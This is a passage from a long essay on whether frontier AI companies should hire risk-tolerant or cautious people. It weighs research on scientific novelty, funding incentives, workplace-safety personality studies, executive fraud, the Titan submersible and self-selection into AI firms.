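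The second large study, *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017), covers every discipline. It judged a paper's novelty by whether its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, giving more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. According to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, only 11% of the 1,056,936 papers published in 2001 that they studied made any new combination. They called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field, and they tracked citations for 14 years.

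Citations to highly novel papers were 15% more dispersed than citations to papers with no novelty, and the highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of becoming a "big hit", meaning one of the 1% most cited in the same field and year. If 1% of papers with no novelty are big hits, then about 1.4% of highly novel papers are. In the worked example, 2.6% of bold hires would clear a bar that 1% of careful hires clear. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is about papers and the other about people, but they suggest that the example exaggerates the rewards of boldness.

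The rewards also come late. According to VoxEU, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited in the first three years after publication, and became more likely only from the fourth year. They appeared in journals whose impact factor (the average number of citations per article) was 18% lower, and their high citation counts came from other fields. An AI company that judges researchers by a year's results, or consults only specialists in their area, could easily dismiss its most original ones. The delay is probably shorter inside such a company than in journals, though, since a better training method can raise a model's test scores as soon as the team tries it.

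### Temperament or conditions of work?

Neither study shows that a certain type of person does better research, because the same scientist can write a safe paper one year and an unusual one the next. Foster and colleagues come closer, finding that scientists who had won any of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists did. This fits the idea that great scientists like to take risks, but the sample leaves out risk-takers who won nothing. Some winners may also have become bolder once they had secure jobs and were well known.

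A researcher's position does seem to affect whether they take risks. Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge*, studied which scholars publish work that uses unconventional methods. Men were more likely to do so, as were scholars at top-tier universities and those whose professional identity already fitted such methods. Professors at top-tier universities may be no more tolerant of risk than colleagues elsewhere, but have less to lose from an unconventional paper.

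*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best evidence on how working conditions affect research. It compares life scientists under two American funding systems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tolerates early failure and gives its investigators long horizons and freedom to change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have shorter review cycles and more closely defined targets. The Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar earlier achievements, and moved into new lines of research more often.

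Because the two groups had similar records beforehand, much of the difference probably comes from the funding. But the institute chose its investigators and may have noticed promise that their publications didn't show. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

James Evans, who worked on the study of chemicals, also blames institutions for conservative research. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, he gives the example of a young researcher who must publish often and so prefers incremental experiments that journals are likely to accept. He suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs did in its heyday, or funding individuals regardless of their project, so that each can spread risk across several projects.

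An AI company could encourage its existing staff to take more risks in their research without giving them a reason to be careless about public safety. For example, it could decide that a well-run project that finds nothing won't count against anyone's promotion. Hiring people for their boldness is less precise, because they also bring their appetite for other kinds of risk.

A study of chief executives provides the best evidence that temperament also matters. In *Pilot CEOs and corporate innovation*, Sunder, Sunder and Zhang (2017) used the hobby of flying as a sign of sensation seeking, a trait that combines risk-taking with a desire for new experiences. They collected pilots' certificates from government records. The sample covered ten years and included 88 chief executives who were pilots and 1,123 who were not, according to McGill University's *Desautels researchers link thrill-seeking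 CEOs to increased innovation* (2017).

*Pilot CEOs and Corporate Innovation* (Zhang, 2017) reports that firms led by pilots had 66.7% more patents and 43.9% more citations to them. These estimates control for differences between industries and firms, and for the chief executive's age, tenure, academic achievement, military experience and overconfidence. Inventive firms might still prefer to appoint pilots, so the researchers also compared results within the same firm when its chief executive changed. Patents and citations were higher under pilots, and the new leader's influence grew over the first three years.

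This is fairly good evidence that chief executives themselves have an effect, but boards don't appoint them at random. A board that wants the firm to become more inventive may hire an adventurous leader and approve more ambitious projects at the same time. The growth over three years would then be partly due to the board's plans.

Zhang and her co-authors also examined pay that rewards executives for taking risks. Such pay led executives to spend more on research and development, but the researchers found no further effect on innovation after accounting for this spending. This doesn't contradict the study of life scientists, because the executives' contracts offered a larger reward for risk-taking, whereas the Hughes institute removed a penalty for failure from the people doing the research.

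It would be a mistake to hire AI researchers based on this result. Chief executives choose which projects a firm funds, and the inventors they encourage may be much more cautious than they are. Pilots also have to pass tests and follow procedures, so people with a pilot's certificate may enjoy danger and also take care to manage it. A candidate's claim to love risk doesn't show a recruiter whether the candidate takes that care.

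Flying is also associated with financial risk-taking. In AVweb's *Do Pilots Make Better CEOs?*, a researcher named Cain, who ran a separate study of executives who fly, says their firms are more likely to make acquisitions and carry more debt. Debt increases losses as well as gains, and a bankruptcy hurts employees and creditors. This suggests that a leader's taste for novelty may affect more than the firm's research, though the evidence isn't about physical harm.

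### Bold bets in AI safety research

AI safety researchers have a similar dispute about their own field. Critics within the field say it recruits people to work on tractable topics, where a capable newcomer can get a result within months, and takes on too few ambitious, risky projects. Nobody knows how to ensure that a system far more capable than its designers will do what they intend, and the critics doubt that many small improvements to current methods will add up to an answer.

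The variance argument suits the critics' case well. If one good solution would be enough, a single success could be worth more than a thousand modest papers. And if nearly everyone works on similar low-risk topics, a mistaken assumption behind those topics could make all the work useless. Some of the critics would therefore look for people who resemble successful start-up founders, who can work independently for years and are willing to believe they have seen something everyone else has missed.

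The comparison with founders has a serious weakness. A founder with a bad idea soon finds that nobody will buy the product, but a researcher with a bad theory about future AI may not find out for a long time, because the systems it describes don't exist yet. Being willing to disregard other people's opinions is useful when those who are wrong eventually find out. Without that feedback, colleagues can't easily tell a rare breakthrough from a confident failure, and a higher rate of breakthroughs helps a field much less if its researchers can't recognise them.

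Defenders of tractable research can point out that people already use today's models, so finding faults in them is valuable even if the methods stop working on later models. Small projects also teach newcomers what counts as evidence. Critics can answer that a researcher who spends five years on problems that yield quick results may never learn to choose a harder one.

The harm a bold safety project can do depends on how it fails. A researcher who tries to invent a new method and gets nowhere loses time. But if the method appears to work and doesn't, a company may rely on it and release a model that it would otherwise have held back. In that case, one false reassurance can outweigh many correct findings, which makes safety research a weak-link problem.

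Neither side has data on whether bold or incremental safety researchers achieve more, and they would disagree about what to count. The biomedical evidence partly supports the critics, since biomedical scientists kept to familiar topics even as the alternatives multiplied. But it also suggests that the critics may be wrong to concentrate on recruitment, because even bold fellows who are expected to finish a paper in a few months will choose tractable projects.

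### Large teams and careful execution

The variance argument is most persuasive when one person has an idea and tests it alone. Training a frontier model, however, takes a large team whose improvements have to work together. Nathan Lambert, who develops openly available models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that an organisation can do a lot of meaningful small-scale research and still fail to produce a breakthrough model. He thinks added organisational complexity greatly increases the risk of "not being able to put it together".

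Lambert thinks companies can easily add people to gather data or build tests, but not to make the final decisions about a model's design and training data. At that stage, the model's quality may depend on its worst part. An engineer's clever change can make training unstable and spoil colleagues' sound work. A team that has tried several brilliant ideas that failed may be worse off than one with fewer ideas that fit together.

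Boldness is still useful in this work. Lambert calls managing "yolo runs" a coveted skill. A yolo run (from "you only live once") is a large training run that combines many changes without testing each one first. Testing each change separately may take too long or cost too much, so somebody has to judge which untested combination is likely to work. But Lambert also warns against leaders who tell a team to follow a technical decision that experiments don't support.

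Some failures may have little to do with the researchers. In a 2025 interview with Interconnects, the AI researcher Ross Taylor said that politics, not talent, limits most major efforts to build language models. He called Meta's disappointing Llama 4 an organisational failure. That is one insider's opinion, but if he is right, Meta would have gained little by replacing careful researchers with bold ones, or the reverse.

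*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues more broadly against betting on exceptional individuals. It contrasts Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher with a study of scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011, which found that papers by larger teams consistently had more impact, even after allowing for self-citation. Other research shows that the most highly cited scientists tend to have their greatest successes with papers that have many authors.

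These findings weaken the picture of the lone genius, but they don't show whether an employer should prefer bold people. Large teams often have more money, and they may attract better scientists. A large team can also pursue an ambitious goal. Sanders and Schneier themselves praise the LIGO collaboration, which first detected gravitational waves. That project needed both a willingness to pursue a long shot and extremely careful measurement.

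Most recent evidence on what makes an AI researcher productive is the opinion of people who hire them. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, Lambert says he wants junior engineers to have an almost fanatical obsession with making progress. He thinks junior researchers succeed through "an obsession with backing up claims". If a new idea improves a model, they should want to know why. He prefers depth in one area to small contributions to many projects, and sees being a middle author on too many papers as a mark against a junior researcher.

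Lambert thinks researchers can try ideas quickly because they check their claims well. A cautious achiever could meet much of his description, although he thinks the best researchers also try new ideas at a high rate. He has no validated test for these traits. His best advice for finding obsessive junior engineers is "vibes", and he asks readers for better suggestions.

AI agents, which can write and run code for a researcher, may change the value of both risk tolerance and caution. Lambert expects them to "push the humans up the org chart", so that every researcher has to learn how to run a lab. If agents reduce the resources each attempt takes, researchers lose less when an idea fails, and the case for taking research risks is stronger. But somebody still has to decide which of the many apparent successes are real. Amplify Partners, an investment firm, argues that the overlooked bottleneck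 in AI research is designing, running and analysing rigorous experiments, rather than a lack of ideas or code. Investors like to find problems that a start-up could solve, so this claim should be discounted somewhat, but it agrees with Lambert's emphasis on evidence.

One person can also have both habits. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei, who advocates judging researchers by their best work, describes his work on deep research, OpenAI's tool for long online investigations. He had "yolo'ed" a series of decisions, and later spent a month on ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. He says the ablations taught him what type of training works well. A recruiter who asked him only about that month might well think he was a cautious achiever.

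## Are cautious people safer in dangerous work?

Failure in a coal mine or a chemical plant can kill people, whereas the variance argument depends on failures doing little harm. Psychologists have studied accidents in such places since at least the 1960s, partly to find out whether some workers cause more accidents than others. Their results are the closest available test of the idea that hiring careful people makes a company safer.

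### Personality and accidents

In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) pooled the results of 90 published studies of miners, nurses, loggers, oil-rig crews and many other workers. They distinguished safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment, following the rules and reporting hazards, from accidents and injuries, which are rarer and depend partly on luck.

The review also covers safety climate, which is what employees think of their workplace's safety policies and practices. It is roughly the part of safety culture that a questionnaire can measure. Some studies used each worker's own view, and others used the view shared by a work group or organisation.

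| | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries | Samples behind the accident figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 | 4 |
| Risk-taking | −0.28 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Belief that one controls events | 0.35 | −0.26 | 4 |
| Safety climate, one worker's view | 0.49 | −0.14 | 27 |
| Safety climate, a group's shared view | 0.51 | −0.39 | 13 |

Suppose 1,000 workers were split in half by conscientiousness, and then again by number of accidents. With a correlation of −0.26, about 290 of the 500 less conscientious workers would be in the half with more accidents, compared with 250 if the two were unrelated. The other 210 would be in the half with fewer accidents. These estimates are rough because they assume that both measures follow a bell curve, and real accident counts don't, since most people have no accidents. Conscientiousness accounts for about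 7% of the variation in how many accidents workers have.

The estimate also rests on only 852 college students, military electrical workers, factory workers and staff at a nuclear power plant. Christian and colleagues counted frequent lapses of attention as a sign of low conscientiousness, which may have raised the correlation, because an absent-minded electrician can have more accidents than his colleagues even if he follows every rule.

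Conscientiousness correlates less strongly with behaviour than with accidents. This is odd because, in theory, a personality trait can affect accidents only by changing what people do, so its correlation with behaviour should be stronger. Christian and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which conscientiousness could prevent accidents only by making people more motivated to work safely. In that model, its effect on accidents shrank to −0.03, compared with −0.10 for safety climate. Perhaps conscientious people avoid accidents in ways that the studies of behaviour missed, or perhaps four small samples gave too high a figure for the correlation with accidents.

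The correlation between risk-taking and accidents is not statistically significant, but this doesn't mean that risk-takers are as safe as everyone else. The three samples (students with part-time jobs, coal miners and forestry workers) had 820 people in total, and the results are compatible with anything from no relation to a correlation of about 0.4. There is firmer evidence that people who like to take risks follow safety practices somewhat less than others do.

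Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015) found in *A Meta-Analysis Of Personality And Workplace Safety* that conscientious and agreeable workers behaved more safely, while extraverted and neurotic workers behaved less safely. Sensation seeking, which psychologists usually treat as part of extraversion, was more strongly related to unsafe behaviour than extraversion as a whole. A recruiter who cares about safety should therefore worry more about thrill-seeking than about an outgoing manner.

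Agreeableness explained more about safety than any other broad trait. This complicates the worry that a company which insists on pleasant colleagues will lose the people who object. In ordinary workplaces, considerate people seem to look after those around them. But most safe behaviour on a factory floor doesn't involve contradicting a manager, which an agreeable person may find harder.

### Do risk-takers speak up?

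Christian and colleagues distinguish safety compliance, which means doing what the employer requires, from safety participation, which is mostly voluntary and includes raising concerns, helping coworkers, whistle-blowing and pushing for safer methods. Participation is close to the kind of caution that matters at an AI company.

Risk-takers did somewhat less of this, with a correlation of −0.24 across 622 Swedish fishermen and workers who made plastics and textiles. That is slight evidence against the idea that bold people make up for their recklessness by being the first to complain.

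The result doesn't rule out that some people argue freely but never cut corners, as Weber and colleagues' revised questionnaire suggested. A general measure of risk-taking mixes social risks with physical ones, so it could easily miss a fisherman who argues with his skipper but checks every rope twice.

The workplace had a much stronger relation to participation. Where workers thought their employer took safety seriously, they participated a lot more (a correlation of 0.59). They also complied more with the rules, but that correlation was a little lower (0.48). This makes sense, since it is easier for an employer to order people to wear a helmet than to order them to volunteer bad news.

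### The worker or the workplace?

The table's last row reports a correlation between groups, which isn't quite comparable with correlations between individuals, so it doesn't prove that the workplace matters more than the worker. Whether one person has an accident this year is mostly luck. Across a group of thirty people the luck partly averages out, so correlations between groups tend to be higher. When individuals are compared with individuals, conscientiousness predicts accidents better than climate does.

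Beus and colleagues found that, even among individuals, workers' perceptions of safety climate accounted for most of the differences in safety-related behaviour that their analysis could explain. Personality still added a substantial share of its own.

An employee who describes both her employer's attitude to safety and her own conduct may rate both highly just because she is cheerful. In the climate studies that Christian and colleagues pooled, 92% of the individual outcomes were self-reports, but the researchers found little sign that this had inflated the correlations. Group climate correlated at −0.42 with accidents in medical and official records, and at only −0.21 with accidents that workers reported themselves, though the second figure comes from just two samples.

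The direction of causation is a bigger worry. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time, and a crew that has just seen a colleague injured will probably think less of its managers. The worker and the workplace are also not fully separate. Christian and colleagues suggest that thrill-seekers may be drawn to dangerous jobs and, once enough of them work together, make the whole group's decisions riskier. If that happens, part of what the studies measure as climate is a delayed effect of hiring.

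Some parts of the safety climate correlated more strongly with accidents than others. Groups whose managers seemed committed to safety had fewer accidents (−0.36), and groups under heavy work pressure had more (0.33). Each figure comes from three studies. These findings matter here because a company can ease a deadline this week but would need years to replace its staff with calmer people.

Good procedures may also protect people from a colleague's carelessness. Christian and colleagues give the example of a worker who is more likely than others to spill a noxious chemical but no more likely to be injured, because the employer requires protective clothing. It is less clear whether a good safety climate restrains people who enjoy danger. Wishart, Somoray and Evenhuis note in *Thrill and adventure seeking in risky driving at work* that thrill-seekers drive more riskily in general and that people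 who drive for work take fewer risks where the safety climate is good. They add that researchers knew little about how these two effects combine.

### What could screening achieve?

Suppose a company used these findings to turn away the least conscientious quarter of its applicants. It would have to rely on an ordinary questionnaire, so the relevant correlation is −0.22, the figure before Christian and colleagues corrected for measurement error. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 61 of every 100 rejected applicants would have had more accidents than the typical applicant, and 39 would have had fewer.

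Whether a weak filter is worth using depends partly on what the company loses by rejecting people. A warehouse with plenty of applicants loses little, but an AI company that wants one of a few hundred people who can do a particular job might lose a great deal, and it would still hire many people who go on to make mistakes. But if a single mistake could harm thousands of people outside the company, even a weak filter might be worth having.

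Some hazardous occupations screen for character or ability rather than for a general dislike of risk. American nuclear plants require a psychological assessment before workers may move around unescorted, mainly to judge whether they are trustworthy and reliable. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the US Navy's nuclear fleet, interviewed would-be officers himself and deliberately put them under pressure. Air forces choose pilots largely for aptitude and medical fitness.

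A good safety record in one of these fields doesn't show how much the screening contributed, because the people who pass also go through long training, follow written procedures and face regular inspections. Measuring the effect of screening alone would require comparing screened and unscreened people who do the same job under the same rules, and few regulators would let unscreened people operate a reactor.

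Screening also makes its own effects hard to see. *The Predictors of Unsafe Behaviors among Nuclear Power Plant Workers* mentions research by Lardent, who identified five personality factors behind accident-prone behaviour in fighter pilots: conscientious, suspicious, shrewd, self-sufficient and tense. Risk-taking isn't among them. This may be because nearly everyone who becomes a fighter pilot is fairly bold, so boldness doesn't distinguish the pilots who have accidents from those who don't. The same could be true of researchers at an AI company that attracts one type of person.

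One study in Christian and colleagues' collection comes closer to a direct test. Borofsky and Smith (1993) followed 53 manufacturing workers and took their accident figures from records. Their paper's title credits a pre-employment questionnaire with reductions in accidents, absenteeism and staff turnover. That is encouraging, but accidents are rare enough that two or three more among 53 people could have changed the result.

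The evidence is stronger for personnel practices as a whole. Christian and colleagues found that a group's personnel practices correlated more strongly with accidents than anything else they examined (−0.46, from three studies covering 129 groups). This category combines selection with training and rewards, so the result supports managing people with safety in mind but doesn't show that selection accounts for the correlation. The more recent *Investigating the Effects of Personality on the Safety Behavior*, about gold miners in Ghana, says only that excluding accident-prone applicants "might" reduce accidents.

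### Leaders who ignore the rules

Temperament may matter more in a chief executive, whose conduct can harm thousands of people, than in an ordinary worker, whose mistakes mostly hurt the worker or a few colleagues. The best evidence concerns accounting fraud, which harms investors who had no part in it.

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, paid for background checks on executives to find past offences such as drink-driving, drug charges, domestic violence and traffic violations. Chief executives and finance chiefs with a record were more likely to have been named for fraud by the American securities regulator. Accounting Today's article on a 2011 draft of the paper, *Executives' Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*, reports that fraud was about 120% more likely at firms whose chief executive had a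 record.

Fraud can remain rare even after a 120% rise. If 1% of firms with law-abiding chief executives committed fraud, for example, 2.2% of firms whose chief executives had a record would. The sample doesn't show the true rates, because Davidson and colleagues deliberately included a high proportion of firms with fraud or errors. They note that they could study only the frauds that the regulator caught and that troubled firms may attract a certain kind of executive, but their results held up in several checks for both problems.

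Davidson and colleagues take a legal record as a sign of poor self-control and disregard for the law rather than of risk tolerance in general, and their study gives no evidence against a chief executive who climbs mountains or left a safe career. It suggests that disregard for rules carries over from one part of life to another. This fits Weber and colleagues' finding that students who would take ethical risks would often take health and safety risks too. A recruiter would learn more from how a candidate has treated rules that protect other people than from how much the candidate enjoys adventure.

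The researchers also looked at executives who owned expensive cars, boats and houses. They were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but firms with such a chief executive had more fraud by other insiders and more honest errors in their accounts. The difference grew the longer the chief executive stayed. There was some evidence that these firms hired finance chiefs with similar tastes and that their boards became less watchful. A leader can apparently make a company less careful without doing anything dishonest.

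The loss of the submersible Titan is a starker case. OceanGate, an American company, used it to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In June 2023 it imploded on the way down and killed all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who had designed it.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the results of the official inquiry. The investigators mainly blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. They also blamed a toxic workplace culture at OceanGate and weak regulation of unconventional vessels, according to The Peninsula. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Titan had repeatedly gone down to about 3,800 metres, nearly six times the 650 metres its window was rated for. Each return must have made the warnings a little less convincing.

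According to Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, the report also singled out Rush, who had ignored repeated warnings about the danger. This is, up to a point, a strong case for keeping risk-takers away from hazardous technology. Rush risked his own life along with his passengers', but that didn't protect them. AI researchers sometimes reassure outsiders by saying that they and their families will live with the results too. The Titan shows that this is little reassurance if the researchers are wrong about the danger.

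It is harder to say what kind of screening would have caught him. In Weber and colleagues' terms, he may have enjoyed danger or he may have underestimated it. He kept boarding his own submersible, so he probably believed it would hold. If so, a test for thrill-seeking might not have flagged him, and the trait to look for was an inability to take unwelcome evidence seriously. In any case, he ran the company, so no recruiter could have turned him down.

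OceanGate also had access to cautious people, who repeatedly warned Rush but could not stop the dives. Hiring another careful engineer might only have added to the warnings. The Coast Guard's 17 recommendations accordingly aim to strengthen oversight of submersibles, improve coordination between federal agencies and close gaps in international maritime policy.

One disaster is not enough to establish how common the problem is, because investigators write reports of more than 300 pages about founders whose vessels implode, but not about equally stubborn founders who were lucky or right.

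### Accidents without a careless person

Many safety specialists think that accidents come from the way the parts of a system interact, and that the people involved are usually doing their best with the information they have. They therefore think that looking for dangerous people is the wrong place to start. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to AI.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some failures are "normal", meaning that a complex system can fail by behaving in one of the ways its structure allows, including ways its designers never imagined. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further and argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because the combination can be deadly. If that is right, a company could hire only careful people and still have a disaster.

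Kroll and colleagues took their title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book about American cars. Nader treated crashes as a problem for the whole of society, with manufacturers sharing the responsibility, whereas the car industry had blamed reckless drivers. The comparison with hiring is useful because there will always be some bad drivers, however strict the driving test, and seat belts protect their passengers too.

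Boeing's 737 MAX-8 shows how careful people can take part in something dangerous. Kroll and colleagues write that the company, under business pressure, cut back many safety activities around a new subsystem. It told regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The version in the new aircraft worked differently in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Two fatal crashes followed. However careful the pilots were, they couldn't allow for a difference they didn't know about.

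The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the risk and were cautious, as some people were at OceanGate, but their knowledge stayed scattered across separate teams and the launch went ahead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the organisation had gradually come to accept signs of trouble as normal, which she called the "normalization of deviance".

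An example from AI gives even more reason to doubt that careful staff are enough. Developers who were explicitly worried about bias built a healthcare model to find the patients who most needed extra care. They used the cost of a patient's past treatment to measure how ill the patient was. But less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The developers missed this despite their concern, and it isn't obvious that hiring people who worried even more about bias would have helped.

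One weakness of the systems view is that most of its evidence comes from studying disasters after they happened. Investigators can nearly always find an ignored warning and a tight deadline, but plenty of projects with the same faults end without an accident, and case studies don't count them. The meta-analyses help because they compare groups that had many accidents with groups that had few. Their results for work pressure and management commitment support the systems view, while their results for conscientiousness suggest that differences between individuals matter too.

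Kroll and colleagues also say that investigators should generally assume that the people who run a system are acting in good faith. This is sensible for a pilot or a machine operator, but it fits less well with executives who falsify accounts. Somebody also has to build and fund the system that constrains everyone else, and at OceanGate that person was Rush. A company that wants good procedures needs leaders who will pay for them and obey them, so temperament still matters under the systems view, but it matters more at the top.

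Even systems specialists such as Kroll and colleagues think organisations are safer when they accept and reward "curmudgeons", whom they describe as pathologically critical thinkers. They also want senior safety posts and honest self-criticism after near misses. Curmudgeons aren't the same as cautious achievers, since they may be disagreeable and enjoy a fight. The meta-analyses suggest that disagreeable workers behave less safely on average, so a company would presumably want some of them, but only in roles where criticism is useful.

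### Known hazards and new ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from jobs with known hazards. Loggers know that falling trees can hit them, and pilots use checklists whose items were often added after a crash. Conscientious people are good at working through such lists. In frontier AI research, there may be no list for the most important decisions. For example, a team that finds an unexpected ability in a new model may have no procedure to follow, and its members may disagree about whether the ability is a hazard at all.

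Kroll and colleagues would object that people exaggerate how new AI is. They argue that real AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment" and that the familiar preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news, are widespread in the information technology sector. That is a good reason to expect the findings on pressure and management to apply to AI. But they are writing about systems already in use and explicitly set aside the dangers of hypothetical future inventions, whereas much of the argument about frontier companies concerns models that don't exist yet.

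Some of the work at these companies resembles work in a chemical plant. An engineer who must keep a dangerous model off the internet during a test faces a known hazard and has a set of steps to follow. If he skips a step because he is bored, the model may gain internet access. The evidence on conscientiousness should apply to him reasonably well, though the correlation was modest even in factories.

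This evidence applies less well to decisions about whether to release a model. A miner who takes a shortcut is likely to be the one who gets hurt, so he has a selfish reason to be careful, which the studies can't separate from concern for others. A researcher who underestimates a model's dangers usually won't be hurt. The studies also count mostly minor and fairly frequent accidents, since catastrophes are too rare to correlate with anything. A laboratory could have an excellent record on small mistakes and still make an enormous one, just as the Titan submersible completed many dives before it imploded.

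New hazards may also call for different traits. Beus and colleagues found that openness to experience, which includes curiosity, was unrelated to safe behaviour. Curiosity may not add much on a factory floor, where others have already identified the dangers, but in a laboratory the person who asks why a model did something strange might discover the danger. That person could also be quite bold in her research. The workplace studies can neither confirm nor refute this, because hardly any of the people in them had to discover the hazards themselves.

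## Who applies to AI companies, and who leaves?

Christian and colleagues suspected that thrill-seekers look for dangerous jobs and, once enough of them work together, make the whole group bolder. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider had proposed a general version of this idea in *The People Make the Place* (1987). According to his attraction-selection-attrition theory, people apply to organisations whose goals and style appeal to them, organisations pick the applicants who seem to fit, and recruits who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Each step makes the staff more alike. Schneider traced the process back to the founder, whose goals attract the first recruits. He thought the process was dangerous because people who think alike may fail to notice that the world around them has changed.

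Interviewers control who is hired, but not who applies or leaves. At an AI company, the most important sorting may be by how dangerous people believe AI is. Most of the students who looked like risk-takers in Weber and colleagues' study simply saw less danger than the others did, and people who see little danger in AI have fewer reasons to avoid building it.

### Sorting by belief

Suppose that every researcher who could do the work has estimated the chance, p, that AI will cause a catastrophe, and that the median estimate is 10%. Suppose also that the log-odds of these estimates, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The curve is then centered at −2.20, the log-odds of 10%, and about two-thirds of the researchers give an estimate between 2.4% and 33%.

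Now suppose that only those whose estimate is below 10% are willing to join. They are the lower half of the group, so their median is the point that a quarter of all the researchers fall below. On a bell curve this is 0.674 standard deviations below the middle:

−2.20 − (0.674 × 1.5) = −3.21

That converts back to an estimate of 3.9%. The typical employee thinks a catastrophe is less than half as likely as the typical researcher does, though no interviewer asked about the risk.

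The cut-off doesn't have to be sharp. If each doubling of the odds someone gives to catastrophe made them a quarter less likely to join, the median estimate among those who joined would still be about 4%.

The same arithmetic works in the other direction for a company that attracts worried people.

| Who works at the company | Median estimate of the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All qualified researchers | 10% |
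| Only people below 10% join | 3.9% |
| Only people above 10% join | 23% |
| Only people above 10% join, and the more worried half of them then leave | 15% |

At the company that attracts optimists, someone who puts the chance at 9% is one of the most worried employees, although she is slightly more optimistic than the typical researcher. Her colleagues may well think she is an alarmist. They could be right about the danger, since the example doesn't specify the true chance, but their agreement with one another is weak evidence because the people who disagreed never applied.

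### Joining because of the danger

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and say they left to build a company that put safety first from the start. If Schneider is right that founders attract people like themselves, Anthropic's early staff were probably unusually worried about AI.

Other people worried about safety also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than today's. Both resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the team began, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, reports that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised.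 Leike joined Anthropic the same month, in a job that looked almost identical. Lazzaro argues that a company's safety record was becoming a way to attract researchers.

Leike's move did not change the number of cautious researchers in the AI industry, but it presumably made OpenAI a little less cautious and Anthropic a little more so. If the danger comes mainly from the least careful company, it is bad for careful people to gather at one of its rivals. They might do more good together if their company shows that a cautious company can succeed, which is Anthropic's hope for a race to the top. A researcher who has failed to persuade a company to be more careful may also be of little use there, so the industry may have gained from Leike continuing his work elsewhere.

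Worried people who join a frontier company have decided that building dangerous systems carefully is better than leaving the work to others. Someone who thinks that nobody should build them may be just as worried but will probably never apply. A company that promises caution can therefore recruit people who take the danger very seriously but have already accepted the main reason for building these systems.

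### Which students go into finance?

Some of the best evidence on self-selection comes from finance, another industry with a reputation for harming outsiders. In *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry* (2023), the economists Gill, Heinz, Schumacher and Sutter tested business and economics students before their careers began. The students played a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, the sum grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. A player who returns more is more trustworthy.

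Students who wanted to work in finance were substantially less trustworthy in this game than the others. Gill and colleagues later looked up the students' first jobs and found the same difference between those who had entered finance and those who hadn't. Employers didn't seem to screen for trustworthiness, since even among the students keenest on finance, those who started their careers there were less trustworthy than those who ended up elsewhere.

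Because the researchers tested people before they had worked in a bank, the banks can't have caused the difference. Studies of existing employees can't rule out that the job changed them. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI, since keeping a stranger's money in a game is different from releasing a dangerous model, and AI companies may attract a different kind of student, particularly if they advertise a mission. Nobody appears to have done the equivalent study for AI, which would mean asking computer science students how dangerous they think AI is and how they treat risks to other people, then tracking which of them join frontier companies.

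### Pay as an attraction

Finance has long paid well, and leading AI companies now do too. In the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering researchers enormous sums, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them. TechRepublic quotes him as saying that Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", which was alignment with the mission, and that some of his staff wouldn't talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

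By 2026 Amodei apparently had the opposite worry. A source told Axios that he was concerned about new people coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*). That is one unnamed person's account, but the concern makes sense. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 took a risk on a company with no product, and someone who stayed in 2025 may have turned down a much larger offer. People who didn't care about the mission had good reasons to go elsewhere until Anthropic offered some of the best pay in the world. Its culture interview then has to screen out people whom the financial sacrifice used to deter.

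People who join AI companies for the money may not be reckless. Axios reports that some researchers fear AI will soon do much of their work, so they want to earn while their skills are scarce. A financial adviser to wealthy technology workers said that even clients who are already rich keep asking what would happen if their good fortune ended. These people resemble the cautious achiever in being careful about their own futures, and generous pay at a well-known company probably attracts more of them than a start-up with uncertain prospects would. But if they care most about financial security, they have a strong reason to keep quiet when a launch worries them.

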